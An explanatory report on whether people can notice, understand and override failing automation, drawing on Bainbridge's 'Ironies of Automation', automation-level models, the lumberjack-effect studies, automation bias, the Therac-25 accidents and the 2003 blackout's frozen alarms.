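# Delegated control in complex systems: whether people can understand and override automated components when they fail

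## Delegated control and what an override requires

In delegated control, a machine acts on a system while people remain responsible for the result. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed and a following distance, and the car accelerates and brakes to keep them. Occasionally the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, which engineers call phantom braking. The fault often lies in the sensors or in the machine-learning software that interprets the camera images, according to van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) in *Framing Automation and Human Error*. The driver is supposed to step in, but van Paassen and colleagues see no quick way to override the braking, and the car behind may be close.

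Pilots, power-station operators and nurses with infusion pumps all supervise machines that do the work from minute to minute. They answer for the outcome and must intervene when the machine goes wrong. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists and engineers have studied whether people can do that.

In this report, automation means a machine or program that does something a person did before or could do, whether sensing, deciding or acting. A narrower definition, common in the field, covers only functions that a human previously carried out. It leaves out new machines that do work a person could have done but never did. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) takes this narrower definition from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who defined the word this way in 1997.

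In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation and monitors it instead of acting directly. An override is any human act that stops, corrects or replaces what the automation is doing, such as pressing a brake pedal, typing a new altitude into an autopilot or pulling out a plug. Some overrides are possible only because designers provided for them. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers. It classes override mechanisms among the fundamental properties of a system, separately from the rules that divide up tasks while it runs.

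### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much control a person has given to a computer. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. At level 7 it always informs the human afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that this is necessary. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human.

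A single number for a system's level of automation leaves out a lot, because a machine can gather most of the information but take none of the actions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

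Adaptive cruise control is at about level 7 on the older scale because it brakes without the driver's approval, and the driver finds out from the dashboard and the pull of the seat belt. The four stages describe the system more fully.

| Stage | What the cruise control does | What the driver still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measures the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle in front | Watches everything else, such as brake lights further ahead |
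| Analysing it | Works out whether the gap is closing | Judges whether an obstacle is real |
| Deciding | Selects acceleration or braking within the driver's settings | Sets speed and distance, and decides when to use the system |
| Acting | Operates the engine and brakes | Steers |

A satellite navigator, by contrast, automates the first two stages almost completely and suggests a route at the third, but the driver does all the driving. The degree of automation depends on both how many stages the machine covers and how much authority it has in each.

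These scales describe devices reasonably well, but it is less clear whether they help anyone design one. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question how well such models predict human performance in complex workplaces and whether designers should keep relying on them. A simpler point from the 2000 paper is less disputed: automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

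### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of that change is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows her title, recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investigators named operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without human operators. Bainbridge explained why this would not remove the problem. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

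Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. She calls this "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Replacing operators with automation also does not eliminate human error, since designers make errors too.

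The operator must now monitor the automation, which is harder than it looks. The owner installed the computer because it does the work better than a person, using more variables and deciding faster, so no operator can check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owner automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see how the operator could judge the results reliably.

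The operator must also take over in abnormal conditions, but Bainbridge argues that manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level by hand smoothly, in a few actions, whereas a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the process like a novice. If the readings then start to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant or their own corrections are the cause.

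Operators' knowledge also deteriorates with disuse. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond quickly to a failure does not have that time and has to act on minimal information.

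When an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong with the process, and correcting it will take unusual actions. The operator then needs more skill than average and less to do, but automation has left them with less skill and more to do. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because operators so rarely have to intervene.

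She ran no experiment for this paper, but reasoned from studies of attention, memory and process control, and from cases such as an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by November 2016, and he judged that the problems it describes were still unresolved. Citations are evidence only of influence, but he also points to later accidents in which the same difficulties appeared.

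Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, identify a more general underlying mistake, the assumption that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. They call this the substitution principle, and it holds only where the parts of a system do not interact. They also object to treating variability in human performance purely as a defect, because people often make an imperfect design work by improvising.

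Developers of small modular reactors, a new class of compact nuclear plant, still often give higher automation as a reason for employing fewer operators. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, notes that no reliable operating data yet support this.

Some automated devices do not need a capable person ready to take over. A lift runs in a closed shaft and opens at a fixed number of floors, so its designers can foresee nearly everything that will happen to it. Van Paassen and colleagues give another example, the digital controllers that keep aircraft engines within their limits, which are so reliable that direct manual control by the pilots would not make flying safer. Bainbridge's difficulty arises where designers cannot foresee all the conditions and a person is expected to handle the rest.

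### Kinds of failure

The problem that person faces depends on how the automation fails. A part may break. Sensors and actuators (the motors and valves through which a machine acts) fail far more often than the calculations do. A part may also work perfectly but be configured wrongly. If a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration, for example, a working infusion pump will deliver the wrong dose.

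Other failures involve parts that work as designed, but in conditions their designers did not foresee. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, during a flight. When cabin pressure failed, a device automatically opened the cockpit door, as designed, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

Parts that work properly on their own can also interact badly. In a fatal Turkish Airlines accident near Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, wrongly entered the mode for the last moments before touchdown and reduced power while the autopilot kept flying the approach. Each system followed its own logic, but together they left the aircraft too slow to fly. A false altitude reading had started the sequence, so this accident, like many, involved both a faulty part and a bad interaction.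 In connected networks, such interactions can start in many more places.

It therefore makes sense to say that an automated component has failed when it does not do what the system needs, whether it is broken, wrongly configured or working as designed in unforeseen conditions. The autopilot's behaviour was an unforeseen condition for the autothrottle.

Researchers have not always used so wide a definition. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that laboratory studies test too simple a kind of failure. In a typical study, an automatic function suddenly stops without explanation, and the experimenter measures how the participant copes. They hold that so narrow a definition limits what models of human performance can explain, as does one that is too broad. They use three aviation events to show what the narrow definition misses, and they propose their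 own classification.

Skraaning later set out that classification in full. Elementary failures are faults in the automation's own hardware, programming, control logic or power supply. Systemic failures arise in the connections, when a misconfigured sensor feeds the automation bad data, two automatic systems work against each other, or the automation runs outside the conditions it was designed for. Breakdowns between human and automation include hidden changes of mode and designs that block an action the operator needs to take. A separate group covers human and organisational slips, such as a faulty set-up or inadequate training.

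The two 737 MAX crashes show why the distinction matters. The aircraft carried software named MCAS, which was designed to push the nose down near a stall. The original version applied nose-down trim for 8.5 seconds and repeated this while its triggering conditions held. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated a stall that was not happening. In Skraaning's interpretation, the automation worked "flawlessly and according to the design intentions" and became uncontrollable because its input was unreliable. We can learn little about pilots in that situation from an experiment in which a function merely stops.

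Some systemic failures are also hard to see. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. At Halden in Norway, Skraaning and his colleagues have begun to test operators on such failures. One operator at a time runs a simulated small modular reactor, in scenarios where the automation conceals process faults and automatic systems work against each other. IFE (2024), the institute conducting the research, listed a second experiment in its programme for a May 2025 meeting. Until there are more studies like these, results from simpler experiments probably overstate how well people can cope with a hidden failure.

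Some specialists would put the effort elsewhere. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main task of human factors research is to specify how displays convey what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it "performs as designed" but an accident still follows. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to widen the unit of study to several people and machines together. Both proposals have some merit. A pilot does not need to know which category a failure belongs to, though an experimenter studying how pilots respond does.

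### The five steps of an override

An override can fail at several points. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and act in time. The machine then has to stop or accept the correction, without undoing it. After that, people have to manage without the automation, either by continuing the operation or at least by bringing the system to a safe state.

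With phantom braking, the driver notices at once and needs only a glance at the empty road to understand. The hard part is acting quickly enough and getting the car to accept the override. Anyone who still drives by hand can then carry on easily. For the 737 MAX crews, much of the difficulty was in understanding the failure. Van Paassen and colleagues recount that Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to treat an MCAS failure as runaway trim, a known fault with a checklist. But the failed instruments also set off many alarms and false readings, and the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when MCAS began to act.

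The chance that the whole override succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(understand, given notice) × P(act in time, given both) × P(machine yields, given all three) × P(carry on, given all four)

If each of the five probabilities is 0.9, their product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the override fails about two times in five. To reach 0.9 overall, each step would need about 0.98. If four steps have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.5, the total is about 0.48, and no improvement to the other four could raise it above 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the five steps are meant to help explain the idea; they are not a tested model of how people behave. The formula does not require the steps to be independent, so it still applies when a confusing display lowers the chances of both noticing and understanding.

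Time adds a separate condition:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available

If a fault leaves ten seconds for an override, and the person takes four to notice it, five to understand it and two to act, the override comes a second too late, although each step would have fitted within the limit by itself. (These figures are invented too.) The person can save time by thinking less, but is then less likely to understand the fault correctly.

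People do not always follow this order when they override a system. A driver may brake first and work out the reason afterwards. For failures that develop at moderate speed, Bainbridge similarly recommends a thoroughly practised response that can "buy time" for diagnosis. If the process can safely run for several more minutes, she thinks an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would automate it. For failures that develop within a few seconds and give no warning, she considers a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

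## How much control has been handed over

Bainbridge recommended automating the response to failures that develop within seconds, which electricity companies had already been doing for a long time. When a tree falls across a power line, a protective relay (a device that monitors current and voltage) detects the short circuit and opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, without an operator. Engineers choose the relay's settings beforehand, and control-room staff restore the line afterwards.

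In most other fields people keep a larger share of the work. The table shows the usual division. An AI agent (last row) is a program that uses an AI model and tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

| Field | What the machine decides | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | How to hold the programmed route, height and speed | Take off, usually land, agree changes with air traffic control, avoid bad weather |
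| Electricity dispatch | How much each power station should generate to meet demand cheaply | Check the results, handle outages, order emergency measures |
| Cloud operations | When to start servers and move work off broken ones | Set limits, write and approve changes, investigate outages |
| Share trading | When to place orders, at what size and price, and sometimes what to buy | Design strategies, set risk limits, halt trading |
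| Driver assistance | Speed, following distance and position in the lane | Watch the road and take over |
| Driverless taxis | All the driving within a set area | Choose the area and conditions, help remotely |
| Automated insulin delivery | How much background insulin to give, from a glucose sensor's readings | Usually enter meals, replace sensors and tubing, treat low blood sugar |
| Industrial robots | How to carry out programmed movements, sometimes with corrections from a camera | Program the robots, clear jams, maintain them |
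| AI agents in offices | Which steps to take and which tools to use | Set the task, grant permissions, check the result |

Counts of robots, taxi rides or insulin pumps measure how common these machines are, but not how much they decide. A robot that repeats one weld counts the same as one that uses a camera to choose its next part. Estimates of how much share trading is automated vary with the definition, because a program may choose what to buy or only split a fund manager's large order into small ones. There is no agreed way to count decisions, so none of these fields has a good figure for the proportion that people have delegated.

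The amount of delegation is hard to measure, even with full records of a single plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, 2018) re-examined a 1998 experiment in a simulated nuclear plant, in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from the number of automatic devices, how long they were active, and how often operators did the work by hand. They could produce almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

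Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, put the number of generative AI users at nearly a billion. They add that these systems automate all four stages of a task at once, from acquiring information to specifying an action. But the count includes everyone who asks a chatbot a question, and most of those people then decide for themselves what to do with the answer. Evidence about agents at work is more anecdotal. Amazon has reportedly said that its junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

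### Why delegation grows

According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, organisations first adopted automation to make work more accurate and to reduce operators' workload, and thereby costs and errors. They also automate for speed. A relay has to act before a person could read the display. A trading firm that reacts in seconds will lose to one that reacts in milliseconds, so once some firms automate, their competitors have little choice but to follow.

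Automation can also make performance more consistent between people. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested several levels of automation in a complex control task. Participants' perceived workload fell as the level rose, during both normal operation and disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level. Balfe considers this a strong case for automation, but adds that a middle level could bring much of the benefit at lower cost and complexity.

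The safety gains from automation can be large. Around 1960, when jet airliners were new, they had tens of fatal accidents per million departures. By about 1970 the rate had fallen to a few per million, and in recent years it has usually been well below one. Automation was not the only cause, since engines, weather forecasts, radar coverage and pilot training also improved. Some of the most valuable devices still leave the flying to the pilot. A ground-proximity warning, for instance, automates the detection of danger, but the pilot has to pull up.

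When a task is first automated, the old way of doing it usually remains available. But keeping both is expensive, and much of the saving comes from giving up the old way. Many airliners of the 1960s carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines and fuel from a separate panel. When manufacturers automated most of that work, airlines could fly with two pilots, and new cockpits no longer had the panel, so a flight engineer would now have nowhere to work in them.

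Manual skills disappear slowly after a plant is automated. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A plant may therefore seem able to fall back on manual control for years after it has stopped training anyone to do it.

The volume of work can also grow until people could not do it by hand even if they remembered how. Suppose that ten clerks each process 100 orders an hour. Their employer automates the work, keeps three clerks and expands to 5,000 orders an hour. If the system fails and the clerks are still as quick as before, they can process 300 orders an hour, or 6 per cent of the total. An employer can come to depend on automation in this way without deciding to, because each step makes sense by itself.

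### Fitts's list

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines, and vice versa. He thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

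Some of the list is out of date, notably the items on memory and pattern recognition. It also has a more basic problem as a way of dividing up work. Suppose a designer applies it to an air traffic control room. Tracking every aircraft and calculating which paths will cross are repetitive and mathematical, so the computer does them. The controller handles whatever needs judgement or improvisation, such as a storm across the usual route, a pilot with a sick passenger, or a failure of the computer itself.

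Each of these choices looks sensible by itself, but controllers used to learn where the aircraft were by tracking them, and they need that knowledge to decide how to send twenty flights around a storm. The designer has taken away the routine work that prepared them for the rare, largely unrelated tasks they still have. A designer who chooses the human tasks for good reasons can therefore still leave people with the "arbitrary collection of tasks" that Bainbridge described.

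*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* predicts that the controller will also have to monitor the computer. Fitts's list does not include watching for hours for a rare event among human strengths. The list is still a reasonable first check on whether a person could do a given task, but it treats tasks as separate items that a designer can reassign freely.

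### The measured trade-off

Researchers call the expected downside of delegation the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. With a higher degree of automation, people should perform better and have less to do while the automation works, but perform worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

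Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the sizes of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by results, and treated conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

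τ = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

Here N is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. If an experiment has three degrees of automation, and performance is best at the highest and equal at the other two, then N = 3, C = 2, D = 0, T₁ = 0 and T₂ = 1, so tau is 2/√6, or about 0.82. A value of 1 means that the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

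The researchers averaged tau across the experiments that measured each outcome:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

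Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation had no effect. The benefit in routine work is clear, and the loss after a breakdown is reasonably well supported. The results for workload and situation awareness are borderline, and individual experiments disagreed about both.

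The losses seemed to be greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. No more than three of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second average rests on little evidence. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. They found no middle degree of automation that gave the benefits without the losses.

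*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes the usual explanation, that people who no longer choose the actions lose track of the situation. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. That does not show whether one causes the other, since a skilled operator may well be better at both.

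Even if the trade-off is real, more automation may still be worth having. It pays on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

where p is the probability that the automation fails on a given occasion, G is the gain from the extra automation when it works, and L is the extra loss when it fails. If it fails once in a thousand occasions, the extra loss would have to be more than 999 times the gain to cancel the benefit. In an office, it rarely will be. In an aircraft or a nuclear plant, it could be. The meta-analysis cannot settle such cases because rankings show the direction of an effect and not its size.

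In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation failed once. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses between aircraft and left participants to resolve the conflicts, while a more automated aid resolved them itself.

Participants who had both aids, and whose highlighting kept working, noticed a failure of the more automated aid 23.6 seconds sooner than participants who had only that aid, and missed it less often, by 8 percentage points. Compared with the miss rate for the more automated aid alone, the rate was 15 points higher when participants had both aids and both failed, and 42 points higher when they had only the highlighting and it failed. Losing the highlighting, the less automated aid, was therefore more dangerous, at least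 for noticing the failure. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

### Whether professionals show the same trade-off

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students as participants. Wickens and colleagues accept that it lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tried to fill this gap by studying licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. A computerised system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system. They worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation, and a valve failed to close during the test.

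Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The experiment showed no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. An earlier experiment, run in 2002 in a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF, had similar results. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. But Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that most of the participants were engineers, and that participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the automated procedures.

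The same slides compare six studies, including these two, that used experienced participants or realistic simulators. None shows performance after a failure getting worse as automation increases, but at least two did not measure it, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems.

Wickens and colleagues raise several objections to the nuclear experiment. The most important is that the valve failed, not the procedure system that was helping the crews. Good support might well help people deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would have to make the procedure system itself stop working or give wrong advice. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare any benefit during routine work with the loss after a failure.

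They also doubt the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant readings, and the experimenters compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also reported that it was harder to stay involved in their work as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

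Jamieson and Skraaning later addressed the question of size by adding two test scenarios from the same series. Automation still had no significant effect on response time or task performance. They also pointed out that the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure. This counts as an automation failure under a broad definition, but it is an easier case than automation that carries on and misleads the crew.

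The laboratory experiments give good reason to believe that a higher degree of automation can make a sudden breakdown harder to handle, but they cannot show how large the effect is among people who have trained for years and work in teams. The nuclear experiments show that automation does not always have this effect on such people when a part of the plant fails and the automation gets stuck. They do not show that the same crews would cope with wrong instructions from the procedure system. Wickens and colleagues call the question open for complex workplaces, which seems right. In design, anyone who claims that a particular crew is immune should bear the burden of proof, because an undetected weakness would appear only in an emergency.

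In their earlier exchange over such models, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a deeper objection. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one cannot predict performance in the other. If they are right, more laboratory experiments will not help much, and researchers will have to study each kind of workplace directly. That would be slow and expensive because full-scope simulators and their licensed crews are scarce.

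Neither body of evidence covers generative AI. Pak and colleagues note that researchers established the classic effects of automation by studying trained operators on limited kinds of task. Most users of generative AI have no such training, and they use the technology for almost any task. It is still unknown whether the trade-off is weaker, stronger or different for them.

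## Noticing a failure

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can override an automated component. Good automation rarely fails, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem of radar operators missing signals during long watches. In his clock test (1948), a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step, which the participant had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times with both visual and auditory signals.

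Monitoring an automated system can be hard work as well as boring, and both may cause people to miss failures. In one simulated 40-minute drive, participants monitored a partially automated car for hazards that it might not handle. They detected fewer hazards as time went on, and fewer when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, although the car was doing the driving.

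Unlike Mackworth's participants, most supervisors of automation have other work besides watching, and they have a machine that usually detects the problem.

### When the machine also watches

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested that situation with a flight simulation. Participants steered to keep a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system corrected most malfunctions, but when it missed one, the participant had to spot the abnormal gauge and respond. For some participants the system's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions corrected. For others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

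Participants caught only about a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed when its reliability was constant, but about four fifths when its reliability varied. The researchers then had people watch the gauges with no other task. They detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The participants could therefore see the failures, but apparently stopped looking when they had other work and the automation behaved steadily.

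Researchers call this complacency, meaning that people check automation less often than its reliability warrants. An earlier experiment with a simulated air traffic display tested for the effect but did not find it. Participants noticed problems no less efficiently when they had a computer aid that occasionally failed. But monitoring was their main task, so the result fits the 1993 findings reasonably well.

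The automation in the 1993 experiment failed every few minutes, far more often than any airline would accept. Real operators may wait years for a failure, and they are better trained than the volunteers, so the figure of one third does not transfer to a cockpit. But the conditions that produced that figure, steady automation and competing work, are normal in cockpits.

Automation bias is a related problem, in which people rely on a machine's output in place of their own search for evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in a 1999 experiment, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described for the industry. Eighty students flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Everyone had the same instruments, which were always correct. The aid was occasionally wrong, in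 two ways:

- It sometimes failed to announce an event. A participant who then did nothing made an error of omission. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of these events, and students with it to only 59 per cent.
- It sometimes recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. A participant who followed the advice made an error of commission, and this happened about 65 per cent of the time.

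Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness cannot explain the omissions. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* draws this conclusion from such a comparison, and adds that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. If an aid raised the response rate by 2 percentage points (an invented figure) when it worked and lowered it by 38 points when it missed an event, then by the earlier comparison of gains and losses it would still be worth having if it missed fewer than one event in 20.

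Errors of commission, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong recommendation, can arise in several ways. Some people do not check the other instruments, some see that the instruments contradict the aid but decide that the aid must be right, and some look at the correct reading without taking it in. Moving the evidence closer to the recommendation mainly helps those who do not check.

The same bias appears with AI decision aids. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy still fell by almost half, from about 82 to 45 per cent. Experience helped these radiologists, but Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more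 prone to errors of omission.

### Alarms that are nearly always false

An alarm seems to solve the problem, because nobody has to keep looking. Suppose that a plant's alarm detects 99 per cent of failures and sounds falsely in only 1 per cent of normal checks. Suppose also that there is one failure in every 10,000 checks. Those 10,000 checks will produce on average 0.99 correct alarms and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

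P(failure, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. A more sensitive alarm would hardly change this. If it detected every failure, the result would still be about 1 per cent, because nearly all the alarms come from the 9,999 normal checks. Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 normal checks would raise the figure to about 9 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000, the same as the failure rate.

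Operators learn from experience that most alarms are false. If 99 in 100 are false and the alarms are independent, about six in ten operators will find that their first 50 alarms are all false. Each false alarm interrupts their work, and nothing bad happens when they ignore it. Soon they silence the alarm and carry on, which is almost always the right decision. Designers can raise the threshold so that the alarm sounds less often, but it will then miss more failures. They often choose a threshold without considering how rare the failure is.

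Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, saw frequent error messages that explained little. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the standard account of the machine's accidents, describes these messages. Some consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. For less serious errors the machine paused, and the operator could resume by pressing the P key, for "proceed", up to five times before the machine required a full reset. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her training had also left her with the impression that the safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

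Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, noticed the mistake and quickly corrected it. When the screen showed that the beam was ready, she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with 6 units delivered out of 202. That looked like another low dose, so she pressed P to continue the treatment.

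In fact the machine had given the patient a massive overdose, and it fired again while he was getting up to find help. The room was shielded, its video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken, so the operator learned he was in trouble only when he pounded on the door. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly a hundred times the 180 his doctors had prescribed, and he died five months after the accident.

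A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that the message meant a dose either too high or too low, so it was not exactly false. But the operator had no way to know this, and the number on the screen indicated an underdose when the patient had received an overdose. Pressing P had always been harmless before, much as it is usually harmless for a user of an AI agent to approve a request.

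The first burst lasted less than a second, so a better message could not have prevented it, but it might have prevented the second burst and the next accident. The hospital's physicist found nothing wrong with the calibration, and the staff treated other patients on the machine that day. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The physicist then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault appeared only when the prescription was edited quickly, as a practised typist would do.

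An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but its independent protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever new students practised on it, and the staff regarded this as a nuisance. A physicist there traced the problem to the software only after hearing about the Texas accidents. The circuits had prevented any injury, but for years nobody knew why the fuses were blowing.

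### When the alarm itself fails

At Tyler, the operator received an alert about the failure but could not interpret it. In the blackout of 14 August 2003, the first failure disabled the alerts. The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

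FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, controlled its network through a computer system that sounded an alarm when a line or other equipment went out of service. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up, and no more alarms appeared. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, so an operator who knew about the fault could have searched the screens by hand. But the system gave no signal that the alarms had stopped, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

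| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company telephones about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it, and the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails. A backup takes over, together with the stalled program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
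| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe that they have fixed it. The alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line disconnects |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

There were other clues. Some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Chart recorders kept scrolling but drew flat lines at the last valid value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The computer staff received automatic pages when the servers failed, but they did not tell the control room. When outsiders phoned to report trouble, the operators compared the reports with their own out-of-date information and discounted them.

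The operators reported the problem 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. By about 15:46, four minutes later, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could still have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. Because the operators noticed the failure so late, they had almost no time left for an override. Another line failed at 16:06, and the blackout then spread far beyond Ohio.

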